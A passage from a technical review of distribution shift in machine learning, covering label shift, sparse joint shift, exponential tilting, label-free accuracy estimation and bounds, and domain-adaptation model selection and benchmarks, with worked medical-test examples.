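Knowing the proportions does not protect against a wrong assumption. In the new-strain example, half of the tests are positive, 70% of people are ill, and the risk after a negative test is 52%. Someone who knew the first two numbers and assumed a factorizable shift would find r = 3.5 and a risk of 46.7% after a negative test. The doctor would send those patients home, although most of them are ill. With two classes, assuming a factorizable shift also excludes any shift that changes the relation between inputs and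 labels but leaves both of their distributions the same, because the only factorizable solution is then that nothing has changed.

### A few features that shift with the label

Inputs usually consist of several measurements, or features, and perhaps only some of them take part in the shift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou call this sparse joint shift. If S is the set of shifted features and R contains the rest, they assume

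q(x_R | x_S, y) = p(x_R | x_S, y)

The weight is then q(x_S, y)/p(x_S, y), which depends on the label and the shifted features but not on the other features. An empty S gives label shift. If S contains every feature, the equation holds for any joint shift.

Suppose the doctor also records whether each patient is young or old. In the source, half of each age group is ill, and the test works equally well in both. In the target, the two groups are still the same size, but 62% of the young and 78% of the old test positive. If only age and the label shift together, each age group has its own label shift. The equation used earlier then gives (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 70% ill among the young and (0.78 − 0.2)/0.6 = 96.7% among the old.

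After a negative test, the risk is 36.8% for a young patient and 87.9% for an old one, so the doctor should treat the old patients and send the young ones home. An ordinary label-shift correction ignores the difference between the groups and estimates the risk at 55.6% for both, so the doctor would treat everyone. The error rate would then be 16.7%, compared with 11.7% for the rule that takes age into account.

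This calculation assumes the doctor knows which feature has shifted. If S is unknown, several choices of S may fit the data. Suppose 70% of each age group had tested positive. A change in how the test relates to illness, with age unaffected, would then explain the target inputs just as well as a change in who is ill, so the two risks could again take any values.

Chen and colleagues prove that the target is identified if the features outside both the true set and any rival set still separate the classes. More exactly, when the features in these two sets are held fixed, the source probabilities of the remaining features, taken as one function per class, must be linearly independent. With two classes, this means the remaining features have different distributions among the ill and the healthy. If at most s features shift, the two sets can contain up to 2s features, so the condition requires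 at least 2s + 1 features in total. The age example has only two features, so it does not meet the condition for s = 1. Its target is still identified because the different rates of positive tests in the two age groups rule out the rival explanation, but the theorem does not guarantee this in advance.

Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, shows that if sparse joint shift holds for one set of features, it also holds for every set that contains it. A practitioner who cannot decide between two features can therefore include both, although each added feature leaves fewer to identify the shift. Tasche also extends the definition to functions of the features, such as the length of a vector of measurements. When the set S of shifted features is known, he derives a correction formula that applies the label-shift formula separately at each value of those features,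 as in the two age groups.

### Estimating a sparse shift

Chen and colleagues' procedure, SEES, looks for a weight that makes the source inputs resemble the target inputs while depending on few features. The version for discrete features tries every feature set of the permitted size and, for each one, uses least squares to match the joint frequencies of small groups of features and the classifier's output. If the assumptions hold and the samples are large enough, it finds the correct set with high probability, and the error of its weights shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the sample size. The version for continuous features builds the weight from chosen basis functions and penalises dependence on many features. Tasche reports inconsistencies in the algorithms that could hamper the search for the best solution.

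SEES estimates how a fixed classifier's accuracy changes, but does not train a new classifier. In one experiment on predicting COVID-19 test results, the researchers sampled the data so that 40% of each age group tested positive in the source, compared with 50% of the young and 80% of the old in the target. Most features changed in frequency, but SEES correctly picked out age.

| Method | Estimated change in accuracy (percentage points) |
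|---|---|
| True change | 15.5 |
| SEES | 16.7 |
| Confusion-matrix method (label shift) | 26.3 |
| Covariate-shift weighting | 1.6 |

The researchers selected the samples by age and label, which guaranteed sparse joint shift. They also tested SEES on real differences between American states in employment and income data, and between years in insurance data. On the employment data, the continuous version of SEES had a typical error of 2.9 percentage points in the estimated change, compared with 5.2 for each standard method. On the income data, its typical error was 1.9 points, compared with 3.0 for the label-shift method and 3.4 for the covariate-shift method.

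The paper states that SEES consistently beats both, but on the insurance data the discrete version's error was 2.2, slightly above the label-shift method's 2.1, while the continuous version's was 1.7. The results are still encouraging because nobody arranged the shifts to suit the method. In simulations, the error often grew as more features shifted. When only the class proportions changed, allowing for a more general shift made SEES slightly less accurate than the label-shift method.

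### Exponential tilting

Maity and colleagues (2023) restrict the weight with a formula instead of a list of shifted features:

w(x, y) = exp(a_y + b_y · t(x)) / Z

Here t(x) is a chosen set of numbers computed from the input, each class has its own a_y and b_y, and Z makes the target probabilities sum to 1. With two classes, the log-odds of illness change by a constant plus a linear function of t(x). If b_y is the same for both classes, only the constant remains, and the shift is factorizable. If b_y differs, the odds of illness can change more at some inputs than at others.

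The method, Exponential Tilt Reweighting Alignment (ExTRA), starts with a source model of p(y|x). Given this model, each candidate tilt implies a distribution of target inputs, and ExTRA chooses the tilt that makes the observed target inputs most likely. With unlimited data and a correct source model, this finds the tilt whose implied input distribution is closest to the true one.

For the rapid test, a tilt with a separate slope for each class has three free numbers after normalisation. That is enough to describe every possible target, so the formula imposes no restriction at all. More input values make the formula restrictive, but they do not ensure that only one tilt fits. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, constructs a source with a positive or negative outcome y and two inputs, u and v, and considers tilts proportional to

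exp(au + (b + cv) · sign(y))

The tilts with coefficients (1, 1.2, 0) and (1, 0.8, −3) produce exactly the same target inputs, but at every input their probabilities of a positive outcome sum to 1. So even a smooth family described by three numbers can contain a pair of opposite targets with the same inputs.

Leaving out the term cv removes the second target, so the shift is identified. Choi notes that matching the target inputs cannot show that this term is absent. Replacing cv with cu, which gives (b + cu) · sign(y), causes no ambiguity in his example, because the probability of a positive outcome in the source distribution depends only on v. Whether a term causes ambiguity therefore depends on how the source inputs relate to the label.

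### What Choi's experiments found

Choi applied ExTRA to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels or a range of values meant to contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, here 90%. It scores how surprising the true outcome is for each held-out source example, then uses the scores to decide which outcomes to include for a new input. After a shift, it can weight each source example by its estimated importance weight. Choi compared this weighting alone with a procedure that also applies the tilt to the model's predicted probabilities before scoring.

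Both procedures reach at least 90% coverage if the weights are correct. If the weights are estimated, coverage for either procedure can fall below 90% by at most the total variation distance between the true and estimated target distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. The procedures' actual coverage can still differ, because changing the scores changes which outcomes the sets miss. A wrong tilt can make the sets exclude outcomes that are common in the target but rare according to the estimated weights.

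In the favourable experiment, outcomes cluster around one negative and one positive value. The input v helps predict the cluster, and u controls the noise. About 22% of source outcomes are positive, compared with 75% in the target with the largest combined shift, where noisy inputs are also more common. ExTRA's formula matched the way Choi generated this shift. Without correction, the sets covered 75.5% of target outcomes, and weighting by the inputs alone raised this only to 81.5%.

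Joint weighting reached 90.4% coverage with an average total length of 2.19. Tilting the predictions as well reduced the length to 1.53 with 89.9% coverage. The reduction within each repetition averaged 30.3% (95% interval 28.6% to 32.1%). With the true weights, the reduction was 29.3%, so almost all of the benefit comes from correcting the predictions, and none depends on estimation errors that happened to help. A simpler two-stage estimator, which corrects u first and then applies the confusion-matrix method to the sign of the outcome, did about as well as ExTRA.

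Choi then let the change in the odds of a positive outcome depend on the noise input u. When the fitted formula included this interaction, tilting shortened the sets by 34.2% and kept coverage at 89.9%. Without it, coverage was 87.5% with weighting alone and 89.2% with tilting. Omitting the interaction did modest harm here, even though the estimated target was far from the true one.

The results were worse elsewhere:

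| Experiment | Coverage with weighting alone | Coverage with weighting and tilting |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial regression, favourable case | 90.4% | 89.9% |
| Artificial classification | 92.4% | 81.4% |
| Gas sensors, batch 9 | 91.1% | 74.0% |
| Gas sensors, batch 10 | 91.3% | 83.0% |

In the classification task, the inputs in each of the three classes follow a bell-shaped distribution. The shift and the formula belong to the same family, and limits on the coefficients make the target identifiable. With the true weights, both procedures covered 90.3%. The loss of coverage therefore comes from errors in estimating the weights, even though unlimited data would determine them.

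For the gas-sensor data, Choi used the first seven batches of measurements as the source and each of the last three as a target. Tilting made the sets smaller in all three, but coverage collapsed in batch 9. In a second real dataset, he predicted crime in American communities, using each of four regions in turn as the target. Weighting improved coverage in the West and South, although every method's coverage was below 90% in the South. Tilting lowered coverage in the Northeast and Midwest without shortening the sets. In the West, it shortened them by 2.5%, but the interval for that change just included zero. Tilting brought no consistent gain on either dataset, and good coverage from weighting alone did not mean that tilting would be safe. Choi leaves open how to decide, without target labels, whether to tilt.

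### Weak identification

A target can be identified in theory and still be nearly impossible to estimate from a realistic sample. Choi calls this weak identification, which happens when very different targets produce input distributions that can hardly be told apart using the available samples.

Under label shift, the share of ill people can be identified from the rapid test or from a nearly useless test that is positive for 51% of the ill and 49% of the healthy, but the second estimate is much less precise. If the share rises from 50% to 83.3%, the rapid test's positives rise from 50% to 70%, while the weaker test's rise only to 50.7%. With 1,000 target patients and exactly known error rates, the standard error of the estimated share is 2.4 percentage points for the rapid test and 79 points for the weaker one. The weaker test would need about 1.1 million patients to match the rapid test's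 precision.

Choi produced the same effect in his regression experiment by making v a weaker predictor of the outcome's sign while keeping the share of positive outcomes and the shift fixed.

| Strength of the signal in v | Weighting alone | Weighting and tilting |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 90.4% | 89.9% |
| Half | 90.4% | 87.8% |
| A quarter | 81.9% | 73.0% |
| None | 72.7% | 49.3% |

With the true weights, coverage stayed close to 90% throughout. At a quarter of the original signal, the target is still identified, but in 8 of 30 repetitions ExTRA estimated that positive outcomes had become less common relative to negative ones, when they had become much more common. With no signal, its estimate had the wrong direction in 15 of 30 repetitions, as expected from random guessing.

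The choice of estimator matters as long as some signal remains. With the signal at a quarter strength, the two-stage method's coverage was still 90.4% with weighting alone and 87.4% with tilting. Without any signal, coverage fell to 70.5% and 58.8%. A penalty on large coefficients can make an estimator return a stable answer even when there is no signal, but that answer reflects the penalty rather than the target.

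### Classes that move or stretch

For numerical inputs, another option is to assume that each class keeps the shape of its distribution. Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013), in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, consider changes in the class proportions together with a shift in location and scale within each class:

target input = s_y × source input + t_y

The scale s_y and displacement t_y can differ between classes. The estimator searches for the proportions, scales and displacements that make the transformed source inputs match the target inputs.

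The earlier example of blood readings fits this assumption. Source readings were spread evenly from 0 to 9 for the healthy and were all 12 for the ill. Suppose a new instrument adds 2 to every reading and only 10% of the target patients are ill. The target readings are then spread evenly from 2 to 11, and there is a spike at 14 that contains 10% of the patients. A change of location and positive scale cannot turn a spike into an even spread, so the spike must be the ill patients. A cutoff of 12.5 separates the groups without error, whereas self-training ended with an error of 34.4%.

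If the input distributions of both classes have the same shape, the inputs alone can't tell us which class is which. Suppose two equally wide bell curves are centred on 0 for the healthy and 10 for the ill, and the curves in the target data are centred on 3 and 13. Both classes may have moved up by 3, or the healthy may have moved up by 13 and the ill down by 7. The second explanation reverses every diagnosis. We could rule it out if we reliably knew that each class can move by less than 7, but that limit has to come from knowledge of the instrument or the disease.

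### Several sources and hidden groups

Besides indicating how much the risks tend to vary, labelled data from several places can support the assumption that the target is a mixture of the sources:

q(x, y) = Σ α_i p_i(x, y)

where α_i is the unknown share that comes from source i. Suppose that 40% of people test positive in one clinic and 80% in another, and a new clinic draws its patients from both populations. If 70% of them test positive, a quarter come from the first population and three-quarters from the second. These shares and the labelled data from the two clinics determine the risks in the new one, even if both p(y|x) and p(x|y) have changed relative to each source. The method fails if the clinics have the same share of positive tests, since every mixture then fits, or if the new clinic has patients unlike those in either population.

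Sometimes the populations are hidden. For example, a sample may include some people infected with an old strain and others infected with a new one, with no record of who has which. If z is the hidden group, one can assume that p(x, y|z) stays the same and only the share of each group changes. The correction is then similar to the one for label shift, with z in place of y, but the practitioner must first learn p(x, y|z) from data that do not contain z.

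Proxy variables can help with this. They are measurements that depend on the hidden group, such as a symptom that is more common with the new strain, and several are usually necessary. The target inputs must also contain enough information to determine each group's new share. The rapid test alone doesn't provide enough, because the share of positive tests cannot determine how many people are healthy, have the old strain and have the new one. Proxies also don't help with a strain that never occurred in the source.

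### The assumptions compared

All the assumptions in the table except location-scale change require overlap, because they reweight source examples or source groups.

| Assumption | What it leaves unknown | When target inputs identify the shift | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | Always | The risk at a given input changes |
| Label shift | Class proportions | The confusion matrix is invertible | Inputs change within a class |
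| Factorizable joint shift | A factor for each input and each class | Only with known class proportions or a further restriction | Effects of input and label interact |
| Sparse joint shift | Which features shift, and their joint distribution with the label | The other features still separate the classes | Too many features shift |
| Exponential tilting | The coefficients of the tilt | Only one tilt in the family fits the inputs | The formula omits a term, or identification is weak |
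| Location-scale change | Class proportions, displacements and scales | The classes have distinguishable shapes | A class changes shape, or two classes look alike |
| Mixture of sources | The share from each source | Different mixtures give different inputs | The target contains a new population |
| Hidden groups with proxies | The groups' distributions and their target shares | Proxies reveal the groups, and the inputs reveal their shares | A new group appears, or the proxies are too weak |

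## Can a correction be checked without target labels?

Any of these assumptions can be false, so a practitioner would want to check one before relying on it. Someone who asks whether a correction works may be asking whether its assumption holds, how accurate the classifier is on the target, or whether another classifier would do better. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In the rapid-test example, both standard corrections give the doctor's rule the same accuracy, but only one implies that a better rule exists.

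### Assumptions that the inputs can refute

Under label shift, the inputs within each class keep their distribution, so the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes:

q(x) = Σ p(x|y) q(y)

The rapid test is positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, so any mixture of the two groups has between 20% and 80% positive tests. If 90% of the target tests were positive, the label shift assumption would require 116.7% of people to be ill, so the assumption must be false.

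A share inside the range does not confirm label shift. The observed 70% is also consistent with covariate shift, and the new strain leaves the share at 50%, the same as if there had been no shift.

More detailed inputs make the check stricter. Suppose the test shows a strong line for 60% of the ill and 5% of the healthy, a faint line for 20% and 15%, and no line for the rest. In the target, 40% of tests show a strong line, 30% a faint one and 30% none. Under label shift, the share without a line implies that 83.3% of people are ill, while the share with a strong line implies 63.6%. The label shift assumption is therefore false, even though the total share of positive tests, 70%, is within the permitted range. With m input values and k classes, there are m − k more equations than are needed to find the class proportions, and each extra equation can reveal a violation.

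Small samples weaken the check. If 85 of 100 target tests are positive, the true share could easily be 80%, since the standard error is 4 percentage points. If 850 of 1,000 are positive, the excess over 80% is about four standard errors. The problem is also easy to miss when software does the correction. If 90% of tests are positive, the EM method for label shift returns an estimate of 100% ill, which looks legitimate unless someone checks that it predicts only 80% positive tests.

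Target inputs alone cannot show whether covariate shift holds, because any q(x) can be combined with the source's p(y|x). *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) lists covariate shift among the assumptions that observable data cannot directly test. A target input that never occurs in the source would be evidence against overlap, but it would not show that p(y|x) has changed.

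The table applies the same reasoning to other assumptions.

| Assumption | Shares of positive tests that refute it |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift with overlap | None |
| Factorizable joint shift with overlap | None |
| Label shift | Below 20% or above 80% |
| Sparse joint shift in age and illness | Below 20% or above 80% in either age group |
| Mixture of clinics with 40% and 80% positive tests | Below 40% or above 80% |

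Covariate shift is a special case of factorizable joint shift, so the test results cannot rule out factorizable joint shift either. An official figure for the share of ill people also could not rule it out.

This makes it risky to reject label shift and assume covariate shift instead. The covariate shift assumption will always fit the inputs, so fitting them is not evidence for it.

### How accurate is the classifier?

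The rule of treating everyone is 62% accurate under covariate shift and 83.3% accurate under label shift, so any single estimate of its accuracy is off by at least 10.7 percentage points in one of the two cases. Garg and colleagues conclude from their identification result that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

If we assume a particular form of shift, we can estimate accuracy on the target by weighting each source error by the importance weight that the assumption implies. Ulichney and Coston extend this method to source data in which only some examples have labels. For instance, hospitals often learn the outcome only for patients whom doctors chose to investigate further.

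Suppose doctors check whether the disease is present in 90% of the source patients who test positive and 30% of those who test negative. Treating everyone would have an error rate of 35% among the checked patients, but 50% among all source patients. Weights that correct for both the doctors' choices and a covariate shift give a target error of 38%. This figure is right only if the disease risk for each test result is the same in source and target, and if checked and unchecked patients with the same result are similar. Neither condition can be tested directly. In experiments with electronic health records, Ulichney and Coston report that their estimator tracked the true target risk better than methods that correct for only one of the two problems.

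Garg and colleagues propose a method that does not require anyone to name the kind of shift. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) works as follows:

1. Give each prediction a confidence score, such as the highest class probability or the negative entropy.
2. Measure the classifier's error rate on held-out source data.
3. Find the threshold that leaves the same share of source examples below it.
4. Count the share of target inputs below the threshold, and report it as the target error.

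If the classifier gets 10% of the source examples wrong, the threshold is the score that 10% of the source examples fall below. If 25% of the target inputs fall below it, the estimated target error is 25%.

Some predictions with confidence below the threshold are right, and some above it are wrong. On the source, the threshold makes these two groups equally large. The estimate is correct on the target only if they are equally large there too, and checking that would take target labels.

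Garg and colleagues first calibrated each network on source data. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for the version that uses entropy. The comparison method trains two networks on the same source data and uses their rate of disagreement on the target as the estimated error.

| Source and target | ATC | Two networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, newly collected or drawn as sketches | 0.8 | 6.2 |
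| Satellite images from later years and different regions | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise and the like | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Online comments that mention particular groups | 7.1 | 16.7 |
| Living-17, same kinds of animal | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 11.4 | 23.5 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 18.3 | 29.6 |

(The paper's text puts ATC's errors outside the last group of datasets at no more than 5.8, which does not fit its own figure of 7.1 for the comments.)

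The estimates are good for many shifts that occur in practice, but much worse when a class contains new subpopulations. In the Living-17 and Nonliving-26 datasets, a network learns a broad class from some of its subpopulations and then has to recognise others. An error of 18 points could easily change a decision about whether to use a classifier.

Garg and colleagues also show in a simple model how the balance can fail. For example, suppose that a group of examples all have the same true class, and their readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The classifier gets readings below 4 wrong, and its confidence grows with the distance from 4. It is wrong on 40% of this group in the source, so ATC sets the threshold where 40% of the group, the readings from 2 to 6, have confidence below it. If the target readings run only from 0 to 5, the classifier is wrong on 80% of them, but only the 60% between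 2 and 5 have confidence below the threshold. ATC therefore underestimates the error by 20 points, even though the label for each reading has not changed.

If the labels change but the inputs do not, as with the new strain, ATC's estimate stays at the source error, however large the true error becomes.

### A bound from disagreement

Someone deciding whether to use a classifier may care more about how bad its error could be than about the best estimate of that error. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) look for a second classifier, which they call the critic, that agrees with the first on the source but disagrees with it on the target.

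For a classifier h and a critic h′, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′)

If the critic's labels were the true ones, Δ would be the amount by which the error of h rises from source to target. Rosenfeld and Garg search for the critic with the largest Δ and assume that the true rise in error is no larger. It follows that

target error of h ≤ source error of h + Δ(h, h′)

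The bound also needs an allowance for chance when samples are finite. At a 1% risk of failure, this allowance adds 10.7 percentage points with 1,000 examples from each distribution, and 3.4 points with 10,000 from each.

The older bound, which uses the distance D, allows for every pair of classifiers in H. The newer bound is tighter because it fixes one member of the pair as the classifier in use. It also has no λ, but relies on the assumption about the critic instead. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. However, people can judge the assumption by considering how complicated the true labelling is likely to be. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that if no simple labelling that fits the source would make the classifier fail on the target, a low target error is more likely than a very complex true labelling.

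The bound therefore depends heavily on how large a class of critics we search. A richer class makes the bound safer but less informative. In Example 7, the classifier has a cutoff of 0.7, a source error of 10% and a target error of 100%. If the critics are also thresholds, the best one has its cutoff at 1. It disagrees with the classifier on 30% of the source inputs and all of the target inputs, so the bound is 10% + (100% − 30%) = 80%, which is too low. If critics may have two cutoffs, one of them can reproduce the true labels, and the bound rises to 100%. But the data and the bound are the same in Example 8, where the classifier makes no target errors.

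Under a joint shift, the bound can fail even with the richest class of critics. With the new strain, the inputs have the same distribution in source and target, so every critic disagrees with the doctor's rule equally often in both. The bound therefore equals the source error of 20%, but the true target error is 32%.

In practice, Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics that take either a network's features or its final scores for each class as input. They train the critic to agree with the network's predictions on source data and disagree with them on target data, repeat this with different settings, and keep the critic with the largest Δ on held-out data. They test the method on 11 image benchmarks and compare it with ATC and other estimates. In the table, a predicted error counts as safe if the true error is no higher.

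| Method | Average difference from true accuracy (points) | Safe predictions | Safe predictions, domain-adversarial networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 18.3% |
| Bound from features | 28.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Bound from class scores | 15.0 | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Bound from class scores, no allowance for chance | 8.3 | 75.6% | 41.7% |

The first column of figures is for networks trained by methods other than domain-adversarial ones. An estimate that erred equally often in both directions would be safe about half the time. ATC is safe less often than that, so it tends to be too optimistic, and its overestimates grow as the true accuracy falls. The bound from class scores almost always holds for ordinary networks, but it is off by 15 points on average. Some of that gap comes from small samples, since a few of the targets had as few as 68 test images.

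Rosenfeld and Garg expected the bound to be less reliable for domain-adversarial networks. Any critic gives a domain discriminator that predicts "target" wherever the critic and the classifier disagree. On equal numbers of source and target inputs, this discriminator is correct with probability (1 + Δ)/2. Training that makes the two sets of features hard to tell apart therefore pushes Δ towards zero, whether or not it lowers the target error. In the square example, the horizontal coordinate has the same distribution in source and target, so Δ is zero for every critic that uses only that coordinate, and the bound is 0% even though the classifier is wrong on every target input.

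### Which adapted model is best?

Training an adaptation method produces many candidate models, because people try different settings and save the network at several points during training. In ordinary supervised learning, they pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out labelled data. Without target labels, they have to rank the models by some other score.

No score computed only from the source data and the target inputs ranks classifiers correctly for every target. Such a score puts the doctor's rule and the rule of treating everyone in the same order under covariate shift and label shift, although the better rule differs between the two. More generally, if two binary classifiers differ in accuracy on the target, reversing the true labels wherever they disagree reverses which one is more accurate but leaves the score unchanged.

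Researchers have often avoided this difficulty by using the target labels that benchmarks contain. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) noted the practice and suggested reading the results as an upper bound on performance. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim examined 49 conference papers from 2015 to 2021 for *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* (2021). Of the 35 papers with official code, 30 had code that selected models using all the target labels. Six papers claimed to use one of three label-free procedures, but the code for five of those papers used target labels.

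Published comparisons also made new methods look better by using weak baselines. On the OfficeHome images, papers from 2021 reported that the best method beat an unadapted network by an average of 32.5 points on the task with the widest gap, and a domain-adversarial network by 20.3. Musgrave and colleagues reran the algorithms with the same tuning effort for each, and their widest gaps were 12.7 and 7.9 points. They still selected models with target labels, so these smaller gaps do not measure how much accuracy is lost by selecting without them. Differences in how they split the data and averaged the accuracy may also explain part of the change.

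They separately measured how much accuracy is lost when a model is selected without target labels. In one task, a classifier trained on Amazon product pictures was adapted to webcam pictures of 31 kinds of object. The best available model was about 94% to 95% accurate. Selecting by a score that rewards confident but varied predictions gave a model with 77.4% accuracy. Deep embedded validation, which weights source losses as is done for covariate shift, gave one with 79.1%. Soft neighbourhood density, which rewards target features that lie close to many others, gave one with 3.2%, the same as random guessing. This score is also high when a network puts all target features into a single cluster. On most tasks, the accuracy lost by selecting without target labels exceeded the differences between the best methods and the baselines.

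A larger comparison had more mixed results. In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) saved a million versions of networks trained with ten adaptation methods and ranked them with eight kinds of score. With the best score for each method, selecting a version without labels lowered accuracy by between 1.7 and 6.3 points on average. But they needed target labels to find the best score for each method, so someone facing a new problem may lose more accuracy.

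Two results on DomainNet126, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, show how much the gain from label-free model selection depends on which adaptation method is paired with which score. When target labels were used to select the model, domain-adversarial training improved on the unadapted network by an average of 6.9 points over 12 tasks. The best label-free score for this method was source accuracy, which ranked the unadapted network first and so lost the entire gain. Minimum class confusion, a method that penalizes the network for splitting its predictions between classes, gained 11.3 points with target labels. It kept 10.6 of those points with ClassAMI, a label-free score that compares the network's predictions with clusters found in its features.

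The same pairing failed when models were adapted from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds. The selected models averaged 49.9% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for the network before adaptation. Musgrave and colleagues recommend the pairing for its high average accuracy, but a practitioner cannot tell from a good average whether the next target will resemble DomainNet126 or the digits. Choi found the same problem with explicit corrections in gas-sensor experiments in 2026, where the harm done by tilting could be seen only by using the target labels.

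Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced soft neighbourhood density in *Tune it the Right Way*, ask researchers to publish how they chose their settings along with their code. They also accept that a small set of target labels may be reasonable for methods that no label-free score can tune. Musgrave and colleagues (2021) object that anyone who has such labels should also train on them, and the problem is then no longer unsupervised.

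## What happens on real datasets when several factors shift?

No label-free method works on every target, but real targets may be easier than the ones in the proofs. Researchers test this by hiding the target labels during training and using them only to score the result. The largest studies date from 2021 to 2023, before the current generation of pretrained models. Work from 2025 and 2026 has not overturned their results, although pretraining changes what a classifier has already learned when training starts.

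A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, then classifies a new image by comparing it with a written description of each class. The captions provide label information from outside the source, such as which of two clusters of pictures people usually call cats. According to *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026), these models still lose substantial accuracy when the domain changes. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) lists label-free remedies, several of which train on the model's own predictions and so carry the usual risks of self-training. The list of class names can also omit some of the target's classes. *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* reconstructs the missing part from unlabelled images and reports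 the best results so far on eight benchmarks.

### Changing the class proportions as well

During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of people testing positive changed at the same time as treatment protocols, the ages of infected people and the virus itself. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue that label shift rarely holds exactly, even where one would most expect it. The paper studies relaxed label shift, a joint shift in which the class proportions may change in any way but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), changes only by a limited amount. It takes the changes within classes from existing benchmarks, where they come from new hospitals, later years or different styles of picture, and does not measure how large they are.

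Their 14 datasets cover images, text and tables, with tasks such as finding tumours in tissue slides, flagging toxic comments and predicting hospital readmissions. Most of the 56 source-target pairs differ little in their class proportions, so the researchers resampled the target examples by class. They drew the new proportions at random around the original ones, using a parameter α to control how much they differ. If two classes were equally common at first, the paper's formula implies that one of them makes up more than 90% of the target in about 62% of draws at α = 0.5, but in only about 0.2% of draws at α = 10. The researchers made two draws for each pair at each of five settings, including one that leaves the proportions unchanged, for a total of 560 pairs.

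Garg and colleagues compared 13 adaptation methods, based on feature matching, self-training or test-time adaptation, with a baseline network trained only on source labels. They chose the learning rate and regularisation that worked best for the baseline on held-out source data, kept them for every method, and took the remaining settings from the original papers. They also used held-out source accuracy to decide when to stop training. Using target accuracy instead made a difference of about 2 percentage points on images and 8 on tables.

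When the class proportions changed little or not at all, the adaptation methods often beat the baseline. But at α = 0.5, the typical result on images fell below the baseline for every method except Noisy Student, a form of self-training that finishes training the network before each new round of pseudo-labels. Earlier work had shown this failure for domain-adversarial networks, but here it also affected self-training and test-time adaptation. On text, plain pseudo-labelling and a conditional domain-adversarial network, whose discriminator also uses the class predictions, were less sensitive to this change than a standard domain-adversarial network.

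The class weights of Tachet des Combes and colleagues improved the domain-adversarial networks in these tests too. But when the class proportions changed severely, the weighted networks often still did worse than no adaptation. The original experiments had used target labels to pick the best point in training, which may explain part of the difference between those results and these.

### Balancing by pseudo-label

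Garg and colleagues also tested a remedy that combines two known corrections and works with almost any adaptation method. It resamples the source data so that every class is equally common. Before each pass through the data, it labels the target inputs with the current classifier and draws equal numbers from each predicted class. If the predictions are right, the two datasets have the same class proportions, and the adaptation method has to handle only the changes within classes.

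After training, the practitioner estimates the real target proportions, q̂(y), and adjusts the classifier's output f to match them:

f′(y|x) = q̂(y) f(y|x) / Σ q̂(y′) f(y′|x)

This is the label-shift formula with q̂(y) in place of the weight, because the training classes were equally common. If q̂(positive) is 90%, a predicted probability of 40% for "positive" becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86%.

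The balancing step depends on the quality of the pseudo-labels. Suppose 90% of the target inputs are positive and the classifier is right for 95% of each class. Then 99% of the inputs it labels positive are truly positive, but so are 32% of the inputs it labels negative. Drawing equally from these two groups gives a sample that is 66% positive instead of 50%. If the classifier is right for only 80% of each class, the sample is 83% positive. Later rounds bring the share closer to 50% only if training improves the classifier.

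The estimated proportions may also be inaccurate, because they usually came from a variant of the confusion-matrix method. That method assumes that p(x|y) stays the same, but p(x|y) had changed in most of these pairs.

Nevertheless, the remedy often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when the label proportions changed a lot, and it altered accuracy by less than half a point when they did not change. Its balancing step typically helped every method as the changes grew. Its final adjustment helped under severe changes, but slightly hurt Noisy Student and two test-time methods on images when the proportions had barely changed. With both steps, methods not designed for changing proportions often beat those that were.

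No combination was best on all three types of data. On images, FixMatch with both steps of the remedy had the best average. FixMatch is a self-training method that trains the network to give the same label to a lightly and a heavily altered copy of an image. On tables, the conditional domain-adversarial network with both steps did best. On text, the unadapted network with only its outputs adjusted did best, so the gain there came from correcting for label shift and not from learning new features.

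These gains are strong evidence that changes in class proportions cause much of the damage and that an approximate correction can repair some of it. They are weaker evidence about how often the correction will help in practice, because the researchers changed the proportions by sampling on the true label. In a real outbreak, the share of ill people and their symptoms may change together.

### Where unlabelled target data helped

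Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, did not alter the class proportions. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets whose sources and targets differ in ways that arise in practice, such as a new hospital, a later year or a different country. Unlike Garg and colleagues, they used labelled data from a shifted distribution to choose each method's settings and decide when to stop training. This validation data came from neither the source nor the target, but from, for instance, a third group of hospitals.

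The table compares training on source labels alone with two uses of the unlabelled data. The results in the best-method column are optimistic, because choosing the best method requires scores on the target data. The last column shows the results when the researchers supplied the true labels for the unlabelled examples. A dash means they reported no result.

| Dataset and measure | Source labels only | Domain-adversarial network | Best method with unlabelled data | With their true labels |
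|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides (accuracy, %) | 82.0 | 68.4 | 91.4 | – |
| Satellite images, land use (accuracy in worst region, %) | 34.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| Animals in camera traps (macro F1) | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 44.0 |
| Satellite images, wealth (correlation) | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.45 | – |
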